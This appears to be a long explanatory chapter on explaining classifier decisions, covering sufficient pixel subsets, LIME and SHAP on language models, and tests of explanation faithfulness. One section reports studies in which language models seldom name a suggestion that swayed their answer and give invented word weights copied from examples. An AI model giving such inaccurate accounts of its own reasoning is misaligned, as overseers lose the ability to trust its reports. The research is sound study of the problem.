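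ReX only requires that the original class still has the highest probability, which can be a weak requirement when there are 1,000 classes. Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, show a photograph that a network labelled "washbasin" with a probability of 0.60. The pixels ReX selected were still labelled "washbasin", but with a probability of 0.04.

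### Decisions that survive on almost nothing

The best-known results of such searches come from networks that are now old. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, applied backward selection to CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. In each test photograph, they kept the 5% of pixels that the search had hidden last (about 51) and set the rest to the average value.

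| Network | Accuracy on full photographs | On the selected 5% | On a random 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.5% | 92.5% | 10.0% |
| ResNet18 | 95.2% | 94.8% | 10.1% |
| VGG16 | 93.7% | 93.3% | 10.0% |

Four people classified 100 of the images with only 5% of their pixels kept and were right 19.2% of the time, compared with about 94% for people who see whole photographs. Carter and colleagues use the term "overinterpretation" for cases where a classifier finds strong evidence for a class in pixels where people see nothing relevant.

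The accuracies match closely partly because the search picks the pixels that preserve each network's own prediction, whether right or wrong. It is surprising that 51 pixels are enough to preserve those predictions.

Backward selection would take about 4 billion runs for a single ImageNet photograph of 299 by 299 pixels, so the team used gradients to choose 100 pixels to hide at a time. The Inception v3 network needed on average 9.1% of the image to stay at least 90% confident. In a photograph of a pizza, the remaining pixels lay mostly on the rim of the plate and the table. They included bamboo in a photograph of a giant panda and sky in one of a traffic light.

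These subsets rarely transferred to another model. One ResNet18 reached 94.8% accuracy on images reduced to the 5% of pixels selected using that model, but a second ResNet18, trained the same way from a different random start, reached only 25.8% on the same images. ResNet20 and VGG16 did about as badly. If the pixels showed the features that distinguish a frog, the second ResNet18 should have recognised frogs from them more often.

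Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, had found something similar in text. Their method, input reduction, repeatedly deletes the word that matters least according to the gradient, as long as the prediction stays the same. One model read a paragraph about Nikola Tesla and correctly answered the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" After input reduction cut the question to the single word "did", the model still gave the same answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

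Questions about paragraphs shrank to an average of 2.3 words. Crowd workers scored 81 out of 100 on the original questions and 32 on the reduced ones. They barely preferred the reduced questions to questions with randomly deleted words.

The model still had the whole paragraph, so it wasn't relying on "did" alone. A short paragraph about Astor's money may contain only one likely answer, whatever the question. But the team found similar results in sentiment analysis, where the model receives only one text.

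"Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult" attributes these meaningless subsets to overconfidence, since nothing in normal training teaches a model to be unsure about fragments. Further training the models to be uncertain about reduced inputs hardly changed their accuracy on normal questions, and the Tesla question then shrank only to "spend Astor money on ?". On this view, a meaningless subset accurately shows a flaw in the model but is a poor explanation of its original answer. In another question, about where the Broncos practised for the Super Bowl, the first word removed was "Broncos". The model answered correctly, but showing the shortest question that kept its answer would not help anyone understand why.

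### Fifteen models, and a conflict about mistakes

Kelly and colleagues ran ReX on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with 15 models, three from each of five families. They knew the correct labels for half of the photographs. The table gives the range within each family.

| Family | Average share of the image needed | When the model was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNext | 5.0–8.1% | 4.8–7.5% | 6.1–12.2% |
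| EVA | 5.4–7.0% | 5.2–6.8% | 6.5–9.0% |
| ViT | 9.9–15.6% | 9.8–15.4% | 11.1–17.0% |
| ResNet-152 | 13.4–14.4% | 13.0–13.7% | 15.5–18.7% |
| Inception | 23.0–25.0% | 22.4–24.6% | 26.1–27.1% |

Kelly and colleagues suggest that the tiny subsets found for the largest models may be a sign of overfitting. They also suggest a less worrying explanation, that these models cope better with mostly blank images. Both could be true, and the size of a subset can't distinguish between these explanations.

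Both image studies tested Inception v3. ReX's search kept 23.9% of the image just to preserve the network's top class, while the gradient search kept 9.1% to preserve 90% confidence, which is usually a stricter requirement. Both studies filled the hidden pixels with zeros after normalising the image. The photographs differed, and the gradient search covered only those that the network classified confidently, but the difference in search method probably accounts for much of the gap. The gradient search can pick scattered pixels anywhere, while ReX ranks pixels through the regions they fall in. Each result is therefore only the smallest part that a particular program found.

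The two teams also got opposite results for misclassified images. In the overinterpretation study, misclassified photographs had smaller sufficient subsets than correctly classified ones at every confidence threshold. Kelly and colleagues found that misclassified images had larger subsets in all 15 models. The gap was about 2.6 percentage points of the image area, after allowing for differences between models.

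The most likely reason is that the studies looked at different mistakes. Carter and colleagues required the subset to reach a fixed confidence, such as 99%, so they could only include photographs that the network had classified with at least that confidence. When a network assigns 99% confidence to a wrong answer, it may well be relying on a small, strong cue. ReX has no such threshold, and the mistakes Kelly and colleagues studied include many where two classes were nearly tied. For example, some of the models classified a photograph labeled "home theater" as "television". When two classes are that close, hiding a few pixels can change the classification, so the search has to keep more of the image.

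The data may matter too, since ImageNet has many similar classes while CIFAR-10 has only ten, most of them easy to tell apart. Neither team ran both searches on the same mistakes, which would test these explanations. Until someone does, it would be unwise to treat an unusually small or large subset as a warning that a prediction is wrong.

### Several sufficient subsets in one image

*One Explanation is Not Enough* (Shitole, Li and colleagues, 2020) shows a photograph of a goldfinch in which three regions each lead the network VGG to classify the bird confidently as a goldfinch. If a tool displays only one of these regions, readers won't know about the other two.

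To find out how common this is, they divided each of 50,000 ImageNet photographs into 49 squares and searched for minimal sets of squares that kept at least 90% of the original score. Their beam search builds several sets at once, tries adding different squares to each, and continues with the best results. For 80% of the photographs, ten squares (about a fifth of the image) or fewer were enough.

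The paper reports an average of about two subsets per image if they may not overlap, and about five if any two may share one square. These averages don't fit its own breakdown, in which multiple subsets are common but most images have only one (79% without overlap and 59% with a shared square allowed). The search also starts from the highest-rated squares of a heatmap, so it could miss subsets elsewhere.

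Shitole and colleagues display up to three subsets as a graph. Below each subset are copies with one more square removed, each with its score, so users can see which squares the subset depends on. In a study with 60 students, participants saw two partly covered versions of a photograph and predicted which would get the higher score. Those who had the graph were right in 8.6 of 10 cases, compared with 5.4 and 5.3 for those who had one of two kinds of heatmap. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) reports that heatmaps didn't help significantly compared with no explanation.

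The graph had an advantage in this test because the question was about partly covered images, and the graph shows their scores. Users could also click on an answer to highlight the related parts of the graph. Another group saw only the sufficient subsets, without the scores below them, so they couldn't see what happens when part of a subset is covered. They did significantly worse than those with the whole graph.

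### Sufficient, necessary and complete

Kelly and Chockler therefore look for sets of pixels that are both sufficient and necessary, which they call complete explanations. The pair "refund" and "rude" is complete for the hotel message, while "refund" alone is only sufficient. Kelly and Chockler also let the user set a minimum score, as a fraction of the original score.

A subset of pixels that is sufficient for a decision can stop being sufficient when more pixels are added. In one of the paper's photographs, ReX found a few pixels that ResNet-50 classified as "ladybug", the same label it gave the whole photograph. Adding 10 or 20 more pixels from that photograph (the paper gives both numbers) changed the prediction to "eft", a young newt.

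To find a complete explanation, the program adds pixels to a blank image in order of responsibility and hides the same pixels in the original. It stops when the network assigns the original class to the first image with a high enough score and no longer assigns it to the second. For the washbasin photograph, the network gave the original class a probability of 0.76 from these pixels alone, compared with 0.60 from the full photograph. With these pixels hidden, it classified the photograph as a toilet seat.

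The class that the network predicts once the explanation is hidden can be informative. For a photograph of a colobus monkey, hiding the complete explanation, which includes the muzzle, changed the prediction to "guenon", another monkey. This suggests that the network uses the muzzle to tell the two apart. The near-identical maps for "husky" and "flute" couldn't show what distinguished those classes.

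The program adds pixels until the score exactly matches that of the full photograph. For the washbasin, this took 82% of the image. The average was more than half the image, whichever method ranked the pixels. So a small crop can reproduce the label, but the score usually depends on much more of the picture.

The same procedure works with other rankings, including LIME's. A tool can add pixels in order of LIME's weights until the classifier gives its original answer again, instead of showing ten patches. Across three models and three collections of photographs, this took about 14% of the image, compared with 4% using ReX's ranking. Using Grad-CAM's ranking, it took about 5% on ResNet-50 but about 60% on a transformer called Swin. ReX has an advantage here because it ranks smaller regions than LIME's superpixels.

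These methods don't work well when a class means that something is absent. If a network finds no tumour in a brain scan, no region of the scan is the evidence. Backward selection returns no features if the network already assigns the class in question to the average input. To explain a "no tumour" result, Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, find a similar scan that the network classified as "tumour" and compute its sufficient or complete explanation. They then shift a small area of the healthy-looking scan towards the pixel values in that explanation until the network changes its classification.

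### The objection about replacement values

Jain and colleagues found that blanks can themselves affect a network's decision, so a subset that is sufficient on a blank background might not be sufficient on another. *GANchors* (2019) describes a related problem with anchors for images, where the superimposed photographs are unlike anything in the training data, and generates more realistic images instead.

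Carter and colleagues found that using average values changed the scores about as much as using values drawn at random from the data, while zeros changed them more. That supports using averages, but averages and random values are both fairly neutral. Shitole and colleagues found that the size of the subset depends on the background, with smaller subsets on a blurred background than on a black one. They suspect that black squares create false edges, but a blurred background also still shows something of the object.

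Kelly and colleagues concede that nearly every image ReX creates is unlike the training data. They reply that the models still classify these images sensibly, and that the pixels ReX selects almost always lie on or overlap the object people had outlined. This agreement shows that the subsets are plausible, but the plate rims and patches of sky in the overinterpretation study were also sufficient to keep the decision.

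The most ambitious reply is to train new networks on the selected pixels alone. If those pixels mattered only because of one network's odd reaction to blanks, a new network should learn nothing useful from them. Carter and colleagues kept only the selected 5% of pixels in every CIFAR-10 training and test photograph. The new networks were about as accurate as those trained on full photographs, regardless of which network had selected the pixels.

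| New network | Trained on full photographs | On ResNet20's pixels | On ResNet18's pixels | On VGG16's pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.5% | 92.5% | 94.9% | 92.1% |
| ResNet18 | 95.2% | 92.5% | 95.0% | 92.6% |
| VGG16 | 93.7% | 92.5% | 94.9% | 92.6% |

They conclude that the subsets contain real statistical patterns of the dataset, but much of the effect may have a different explanation. In the table, accuracy depends almost entirely on which network selected the pixels, and hardly at all on which network learned from them. ResNet20 even did better on 51 pixels selected by ResNet18 than on whole photographs. Deleting 95% of a photograph can't add information about what it shows, but selecting which pixels to keep can, because the search keeps different pixels depending on the class that ResNet18 predicted. A new network can therefore learn to infer ResNet18's prediction from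 which pixels remain.

Random pixels can't reveal the class in this way. Networks trained and tested on a random 5% of each photograph reached 50% to 54% accuracy, about five times the rate expected from guessing. A few dozen scattered pixels therefore carry information about the class, but this experiment doesn't show that they carry enough for 92% to 95% accuracy.

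## Asking a language model which words decided its answer

A hotel chain can find complaints without training a classifier by sending each message to a general-purpose language model with a prompt such as "Is this a complaint? Answer yes or no." LIME and SHAP still work on this kind of classifier if they can get a score from it. The hotel chain can also ask the model which words mattered, and most models will reply with a list.

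### Getting a score from a text answer

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and calculates a probability for every possible next token. If the provider reveals these probabilities, the classifier score is the probability the model calculates for "yes". For answers of several tokens, *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2024) averages the logarithms of the tokens' probabilities.

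Many commercial models return only text, not probabilities. A tool can then send the same question repeatedly and use the share of "yes" answers as the score, but this can miss small changes in probability. Suppose deleting "rude" lowers the true probability of "yes" from 0.99 to 0.93. If the tool collects ten answers for the edited text, all ten will still be "yes" about half the time, and the word will appear to have no effect.

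Asking the model how confident it is works even less well. *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?* (Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues, 2023) tested this with ChatGPT on 100 sentences from film reviews. The answers were mostly round numbers and seldom changed when a word was deleted. In one of two set-ups, the stated confidence stayed exactly the same for 83% of words. One favourable review got 0.90 in full and still got 0.80 when cut to "One of the , movies ."

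The other difficulty is the amount of computation required. LIME makes 5,000 copies by default, which means 5,000 requests, each containing the whole prompt. Huang and colleagues cut this to ten copies per token, or 183 for an average sentence, and one explanation still took about 20 minutes. Long prompts require more computation because they have more features to estimate and each copy takes longer to process.

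If the model's internals are accessible, explaining an answer can take less computation. Language models contain many attention heads, components that combine information from earlier tokens, and each head calculates how much every token contributes. Simple averages of these numbers don't reliably show which tokens matter. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) instead use the results of removing tokens to learn how much weight to give each head. Their method performs about as well as one that removes tokens many times for every explanation.

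### Grouping words into phrases

Dividing the text into fewer parts also reduces the computation needed. PartitionSHAP, the SHAP library's default method for text, splits a text into clusters of tokens and gives every token in a cluster the same score. MExGen, which Monteiro Paes and colleagues built, divides the text by grammar instead. It first calculates weights for whole sentences, then splits only the highest-weighted ones into phrases or words and calculates again.

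At ten copies per feature, weighting every word in a 300-word text would take 3,000 copies. If the text has 20 sentences of 15 words, MExGen would use 200 copies to weight the sentences. Splitting one sentence into words would then give 34 features (15 words and the 19 remaining sentences), which need another 340 copies, for a total of 540.

MExGen's version of LIME also keeps its copies close to the original by removing only two or three features at a time. The (1 OR 1) problem therefore returns if four sentences mention the refused refund and any one of them is enough for "complaint". All four get a weight near zero, and MExGen will probably examine a different sentence more closely.

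Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested MExGen on summaries and answers to questions, not on classification. They removed the highest-ranked tokens and measured how much less likely the original output became. For one summarising model, MExGen's version of LIME scored 14.7 (higher is better) and PartitionSHAP scored 10.7. The crudest method, which removes MExGen's sentences and phrases one at a time, scored 14.1, so most of the improvement for that model seems to come from how MExGen divides the text. But for a larger model that returned only text, the crudest method scored 18.4, below PartitionSHAP's 20.0.

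Sentences also seem to be more informative to a reader than single words. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) ran a forward simulation with a language model, GPT-5-mini, in place of a person. GPT-5-mini received a passage, a question and a smaller model's answer, and had to predict the smaller model's answer to a second question about the same passage. Showing it the sentence that MExGen ranked highest raised the share of exact matches by 10 to 17 percentage points, depending on the model. Showing it the highest-ranked word made almost no difference (between −1.1 and +0.6 points). Showing both helped less than showing the sentence alone.

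### CafGa: letting the user choose the groups

*CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) lets users choose how to group words into features. The user enters a prompt and a rule to check answers against, such as "contains 'no'". They start with words, sentences or paragraphs as features and can then select any phrase to make it a separate feature. CafGa removes groups at random, requests ten answers to each resulting prompt, and estimates a Shapley value for each group from the share of answers that satisfy the rule. It also plots how this share changes as it removes or restores the highest-weighted groups, and calculates a fidelity score from the curves.

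In the worked example, GPT-4o-mini decides whether to recommend a restaurant whose only dish is steak tartare to a customer who loves steak but won't eat raw meat. It correctly answers "no". When whole sentences are weighted, the two with the relevant facts get the highest weights. The user then separates phrases such as "signature and only dish" from the rest, which raises the fidelity score from 0.77 to 0.96, and concludes that the model reasoned correctly.

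That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The weights show that the phrases influenced the answer, but not that the model combined them in the right way. The user also chose the phrase boundaries already knowing the right reasoning. The fidelity score offers some protection against grouping words to fit that reasoning, but Boyle and colleagues acknowledge that it is partly circular, because both the explanation and its score come from removing words.

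In the first of the CafGa user study's two stages, ten people, six of them with machine-learning experience, used CafGa to explain answers on five kinds of task, from review sentiment to questions about long articles. On a scale from 1 to 7, the experienced users gave it 5.0 for ease of use and the novices gave it 3.0. Both groups found it helpful for understanding the model (5.8 and 6.3).

Four other experts then compared these explanations with automatic ones in sets of three and chose the most helpful in each set. They preferred the human-made explanation 64% of the time, MExGen's 28% and PartitionSHAP's 8%. With only four judges, the exact percentages are unreliable. Like other ratings, the choices show how plausible the explanations seemed, and people naturally like phrases that other people have picked out.

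### Lists that the model writes itself

Asking the model for the decisive words takes at most one request, but the list may be a guess at what a person would underline. *Learning to Explain* (2026) compares a language model's highlights on film reviews with human ones. With a prompt refined on 30 hand-marked examples, the model found 77% of the words that people had marked, and people had marked 58% of the words it highlighted. This agreement doesn't show which words the model used to reach its answer.

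Huang and colleagues asked ChatGPT to give every word a weight between −1 and 1. Sentences averaged 18 words, but in one set-up ChatGPT used, on average, fewer than three different weights per sentence. When the prompt included worked examples, ChatGPT copied numbers from them. One example gave "great" a weight of 0.825, and ChatGPT gave "great" exactly 0.825 in the next review too, so that weight can hardly measure how the word affected the second decision.

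Even so, these weights did about as well as LIME's when the researchers removed the top words and checked ChatGPT's answers. The two kinds of explanation often differed on which words mattered, which suggests that neither was very good or that the test could barely distinguish them. The latter is quite likely, because ChatGPT's confidence changed so little when words were missing.

Asking for an explanation also made ChatGPT less accurate. It classified 92% of the sentences correctly when it gave only a verdict and a confidence, 88% when it had to add word weights afterwards, and 85% when it had to write the weights first. If the hotel adds "and list the decisive words" to its prompt, it may therefore get explanations of a slightly different, less accurate complaint detector.

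### Removing the words that the model named

Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, set out a simple check:

1. Ask the model to classify the text.
2. Ask it to list the most important words, without which nobody could determine the class.
3. Replace those words with a marker that shows something is missing.
4. Start a new session and ask for the class again, allowing "unknown" as an answer.

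The explanation passes if the model can no longer classify the text. The test uses a new session because a model that can still see its earlier list might change its answer just to match that list.

Madsen and colleagues tried this on five models from the Llama2, Falcon and Mistral families, and the results depended heavily on the model and the task. Mistral's lists were far better than any other model's for film reviews. The largest Llama2 model passed consistently only on two other tasks, locating a character in a short story and judging whether a statement follows from a text.

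Failing this check doesn't prove that the model named the wrong words. In the hotel complaint, either "refund" or "rude" is enough on its own for the linear classifier, so if a model behaves the same way and names only "rude", deleting that word won't change its answer. The check tests whether the named words were necessary, so a true but incomplete list can fail it. A very long list passes too easily.

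Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, limited each explanation to one word to avoid the problem of long lists. They used Tulu-2, a pair of older open models, and counted how often removing that word changed the label. They then trained the models on 50,000 examples that treated the word whose removal had most lowered the label's probability as the correct explanation.

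| Task | 7B model, before | After training | 13B model, before | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of a tweet | 12.0% | 30.0% | 14.0% | 25.5% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 19.9% | 45.7% | 17.7% | 29.9% |
| Topic of a news story | 24.8% | 19.9% | 18.5% | 28.1% |

The percentages in the first column are low partly because many texts contain no single word that decides the label, so 100% was never possible. On a sample of 1,000 tweets, removing the word with the greatest measured effect changed the smaller model's label only 34% of the time. Removing the word that the untrained model named changed the label 12% of the time, roughly a third as often. Training closed most of that gap on tweets.

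### Tests on current models

The most recent removal test concerns a piece of the prompt larger than a word. *Did the Model Use That?* (Zhou, Sang and colleagues, 2026) asked eleven leading commercial models 1,708 questions about trivia and common misconceptions. Each prompt included a user's suggested answer, and the models had to end with a line naming any supplied information their answer depended on, or "none".

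The researchers then removed the suggestion and asked four more times. They counted the suggestion as influential if the model had followed it but gave that answer at most once in the four reruns, and as not influential if the model had rejected it or gave the same answer in at least three reruns. The table shows how often some of the models named the suggestion in each case.

| Model | Suggestion influential | Suggestion not influential |
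|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 71% | 65% |
| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 23% |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 17% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10% | 2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1% | 0% |

Most of the models hardly ever mentioned a suggestion that had changed their answer. GPT-5 mini often mentioned suggestions, but it did so almost as often when they had made no difference. The average of the two success rates (mentioning suggestions that changed the answer and leaving out those that didn't) was between 0.50 and 0.66 for all eleven models. Guessing would give 0.50.

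Wrong suggestions swayed the models on at most 12% of questions. The kind of information mattered too. Gemini 3.1 Pro named an answer key hidden in its standing instructions in 92% of the cases where the key influenced its answer, and never when it didn't. Zhou and colleagues did not test single words, but a model that fails to report the influence of a whole sentence probably can't be trusted to pick out the decisive word in a long message.

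Training also helped here. Zhou and colleagues took answers from Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and rewrote only the last line to match the results of the reruns. After training on these corrected answers, the model named influential suggestions 68% of the time instead of 6%, but its false mentions rose from 1% to 10%. The original model barely improved when told to name only information that had changed its answer.

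*Walk the Talk?* (Matton, 2025) applies a similar idea to concepts. A second language model rewrites the question so that one concept changes, for example a person's gender, and the effect on the answer shows whether that concept mattered. Some explanations hid the influence of a social bias, and on medical questions some were wrong about which evidence had affected the answer.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports more encouraging results. Models predicted another model's behaviour more accurately, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, when they were given that model's own explanations. For the best models, the explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions.

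These results are compatible, because an explanation can convey a general rule, such as "requests for money back count as complaints", and so help predict the model's answers in most new cases, while leaving out an influence that changes one answer in twenty. Some of the benefit may also come from information about the task rather than about the model. In Hong and Roth's test, step-by-step reasoning that Llama-3 wrote before answering improved predictions of Llama-3's answers by 24 points and of other models' answers by 18. Explanations that the models wrote after answering improved predictions of those models' own answers by only 3 to 4 points.

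### Crops that a model takes before answering

Vision-language models accept images as well as text. When prompted to explain why it labelled a photograph "ferry", such a model may output the coordinates of a rectangle around the passenger windows, the visual equivalent of a list of words. Only a removal test can show whether that region affected the label.

Some systems instead let the model request a crop before it answers. A program cuts out the region, enlarges it and returns it to the model as a second image. The crop can add detail that the first image lacked. If the system shrinks a photograph from 4,000 pixels across to 1,000, a ship's name 80 pixels wide is reduced to 20 and becomes illegible, but a crop from the original keeps it readable.

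A crop made from LIME's weights after a decision estimates which parts of the image influenced it. When a model requests a crop before answering, the crop becomes part of its input, so the record proves that the model received those pixels, but not that they affected the answer. The model usually still has the whole photograph and might have answered "ferry" without the crop.

Two tests would distinguish these possibilities. Rerunning the last step with the whole photograph but without the crop shows whether the closer look changed the answer. Covering the windows in both images shows whether the answer depended on that region. If the model sees only the crop when it answers, the crop is a sufficient subset by construction.

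The model's own account of the crop can't replace these reruns. Zhou and colleagues found that the untrained Qwen3-8B named a web search result in 94% of the cases where the result had changed its answer, but also in 49% of the cases where it hadn't. Those results were text, but a requested crop reaches the model in much the same way, as the output of a tool.

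## Testing whether the highlighted features are the ones the classifier used

Researchers test highlighted features indirectly because they have no record of which features a large network used for a particular prediction. Each test depends on an assumption that may be false.

### Classifiers with a known answer

One option is to explain a classifier simple enough that anyone can read off the features it uses. Ribeiro and colleagues did this with 2,000 book reviews and 2,000 DVD reviews. They trained logistic regressions and decision trees to use at most ten words for any review, then measured LIME's recall, the share of the words the classifier used that were among LIME's top ten. LIME averaged above 90% recall for both kinds of classifier and both sets of reviews. A method that removed one word at a time did much worse on the decision trees, because changing a single word often leaves a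 tree's output the same.

This result may not carry over to large networks. A logistic regression adds up coefficients, much like the linear model that LIME fits, so LIME should do well on it. The test also used 15,000 copies per explanation, three times the software's default for text. Recall also doesn't fall when LIME lists irrelevant words. If a classifier used four words and LIME's top ten include all four, recall is 100%. A large network may respond to hundreds of words in combination, and then no short list is correct. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a faithful linear explanation may not exist if the classifier is highly non-linear even near the input.

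They also tested LIME on classifiers that people can't interpret directly, including a forest of 1,000 trees. They labeled a random quarter of the features untrustworthy, then removed them to see which predictions changed. LIME's weights predicted these changes significantly better than the three alternatives did, for every classifier and on both datasets.

To test explanations of networks, researchers sometimes create artificial data in which only certain features predict the label, then check whether the explanation highlights them. Baer, Zhang and colleagues point out in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) that even a very accurate network may not rely on the intended features. Suppose every image of one class contains a small red square. A network could learn to measure the total amount of red in the image instead of detecting the square, and the test would then mark an accurate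 explanation as wrong.

### Deletion and insertion

Deletion and insertion, the two scores from the document study, test an explanation on the original classifier. If the explanation is right, the classifier's score should fall quickly as the highest-weighted features are removed (a low average is good) and rise quickly as they are put back (a high average is good). *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) applies the test to malaria images. Its insertion curve starts at an image filled with mean values, where the classifier's confidence is near zero, and ends at the full image.

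In the hotel guest's complaint, the three words with the largest positive weights in the linear classifier are "refund", "rude" and "refused", in that order. To see how the tests compare two explanations, suppose a faulty tool ranks them "rude", "refused", "refund".

| Words removed or restored | Deletion, correct order | Deletion, faulty order | Insertion, correct order | Insertion, faulty order |
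|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Average | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.65 |

The correct order scores best on both tests, but this doesn't always happen with real classifiers. If either of two insults is enough for the classifier to predict "complaint", deleting the first barely changes the curve, so a correct top word looks like a mistake.

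The classifier may also react to the blacking out itself rather than to the missing evidence. Jain and colleagues found that blacking out random squares changed ResNet-50's predictions about as quickly as blacking out the highlighted ones. The document study by Telnoff and colleagues may show the same problem. Of the methods they tried for dividing the image into regions, Quickshift had the second-best deletion score but the worst insertion score. This could happen if the classifier loses confidence when almost anything is black, because the deletion score would then be excellent whatever order the regions were removed in. Reporting both scores, along with the scores for a random order, makes such cases easier to spot.

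The tests also favour methods that resemble them. A search that always removes the patch whose loss lowers the score most will do very well on the deletion test, even if the score falls only because the image looks strange. Baer and colleagues add that different versions of these tests can give conflicting results, and that the results can vary with the predicted class.

### Removing features and retraining

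Hooker and colleagues designed ROAR, short for "Remove and Retrain", to deal with the strange images. It works like this:

1. Explain the classifier's prediction for every image in the training and test sets.
2. Replace the highest-weighted part of each image, say 30% of the pixels, with an uninformative value.
3. Train a new classifier on the altered images and measure its accuracy.
4. Do the same with randomly chosen pixels and compare the two accuracies.

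The new classifier was trained on many images with gaps, so it shouldn't make errors just because gaps are unfamiliar. If removing the highlighted pixels lowers its accuracy more than removing random pixels does, the highlighted pixels carried useful information. According to *Position* (2026), many popular methods did no better in this test than choosing pixels at random, and their ranking varied between datasets.

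However, ROAR tests a different classifier from the one being explained. Suppose almost every complaint that contains "refund" also contains "money", and the original classifier uses only "refund". An explanation that highlights "refund" is correct. But a new classifier trained with that word removed everywhere can learn to use "money" and be just as accurate, so ROAR would give the explanation a low score.

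The shape of the gaps can also reveal the label. If an explanation outlines birds accurately, the new classifier may learn to recognise bird-shaped holes. In ROAR, this would keep accuracy high and make a good explanation look bad. Something similar may have happened when Carter and colleagues trained networks on the 5% of pixels that another network's search had selected.

ROAR is also impractical for many users. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, note that people often need explanations of models they can't access, let alone retrain. Because ROAR measures accuracy over a whole dataset, it also can't show whether a particular explanation is right.

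### Randomising the classifier

In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues proposed a check that takes less work: destroy what the network has learned and see whether the explanation changes. A tester can replace the network's learned parameters with random numbers, usually layer by layer, or train a network on shuffled labels. If the highlighted regions stay the same, they can't depend much on what the network had learned. A program that traces the edges in a photograph would fail this check, because it outlines the same edges whatever the network has learned. Díaz Esteban-Herreros, Muñoz-Valero and colleagues (2026) call such procedures sanity checks in *A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification*.

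Researchers later disputed how much a failure proves. The filters in a network with random parameters still respond more to a sharp edge than to an empty wall, so an accurate explanation of that network might highlight some of the same places as an explanation of the trained one. This is especially likely if the photograph shows one object against a plain background. Whether a method fails also depends on how the tester measures the similarity of two maps.

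Passing the check doesn't prove much either. A method that used the network's parameters only to generate a map of meaningless noise would pass, because its map would change completely when the parameters were randomised.

A related check is to keep the same classifier but generate an explanation for a different class. *Contrast-CAT* (2025) compared how text explanation methods ranked the same words for different classes. Three methods, including one that uses raw attention values, ranked the words almost identically for each class. *CASE* (2025) found a milder version of the problem in images. For an older network called VGG, most methods' maps for the two most likely classes overlapped by more than half. Similarly, Rudin's maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" were nearly identical.

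Explanations for different classes can legitimately highlight some of the same features. If a classifier has only two classes, their probabilities add up to 1, so each LIME weight for one class is the negative of its weight for the other. Ranking the words by the absolute size of their weights therefore gives the same order for both classes. A classifier might also rely on the head to recognize each of two similar dog breeds.

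### Repeatability

LIME draws its copies at random, so its top features can change from one run to the next. Suppose two patches have true weights of 0.10 and 0.09, LIME uses 1,000 copies that count equally, and the linear model's predictions typically differ from the classifier's scores by 0.2. The random error in each weight is typically about 2 × 0.2/√1,000 = 0.013, which is larger than the 0.01 gap between the weights. LIME would put the patches in the wrong order in roughly 29% of runs. With 16,000 copies, it would do so in about 1%.

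Spearman's rank correlation measures how similar two rankings are. For n features it is

ρ = 1 − 6 · Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a feature's two ranks. It is 1 if the rankings are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Kendall's W extends the idea to m rankings:

W = 12 · S / (m²(n³ − n))

To calculate S, add up each feature's ranks, subtract the average of these sums from each one, square the differences and add them up. Here are three invented runs on the same five patches:

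| Patch | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Sum of ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 2 | 8 |
| D | 4 | 5 | 4 | 13 |
| E | 5 | 4 | 5 | 14 |

The first two runs have a correlation of 1 − 6 × 4/120 = 0.8. The average rank sum is 9, so S = 25 + 9 + 1 + 16 + 25 = 76 and W = 0.84. W is 1 when all the rankings are identical, but it must be interpreted carefully when there are few runs, because unrelated rankings from m runs give an average W of 1/m, which is 0.33 for three runs and 0.5 for two.

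Neither measure is well suited to a display of only the top few features, because both cover the whole ranking. Suppose an image has 100 patches and the top three swap places with the next three. The rank correlation is still 0.9997, but a user shown only the top three would see three different patches.

The simplest way to make LIME more repeatable is to use more copies, but halving the random error takes four times as many. Telnoff and colleagues list several variants that change how LIME draws its copies, how much each copy counts or what kind of model it fits. GLIME, for example, draws copies close to the original, whereas standard LIME may draw many distant copies and then give them almost no influence. BayesLIME calculates a range of plausible values for each weight, so users can see when two patches have weights too close to rank. Telnoff and colleagues observe that the studies behind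 these variants typically improve one component at a time. In their own tests, repeatability depended heavily on how the image was divided.

A repeatable explanation can still be wrong, because repeating a calculation reveals only random errors. Setting the random seed (the number that determines the software's random choices) makes LIME return the same list every time, but with the same error. A tool that always highlighted the centre of the image would also be perfectly repeatable. Using more altered copies of the input doesn't correct a bad replacement value either, such as the mean colour that hides the brightness classifier's only cue.

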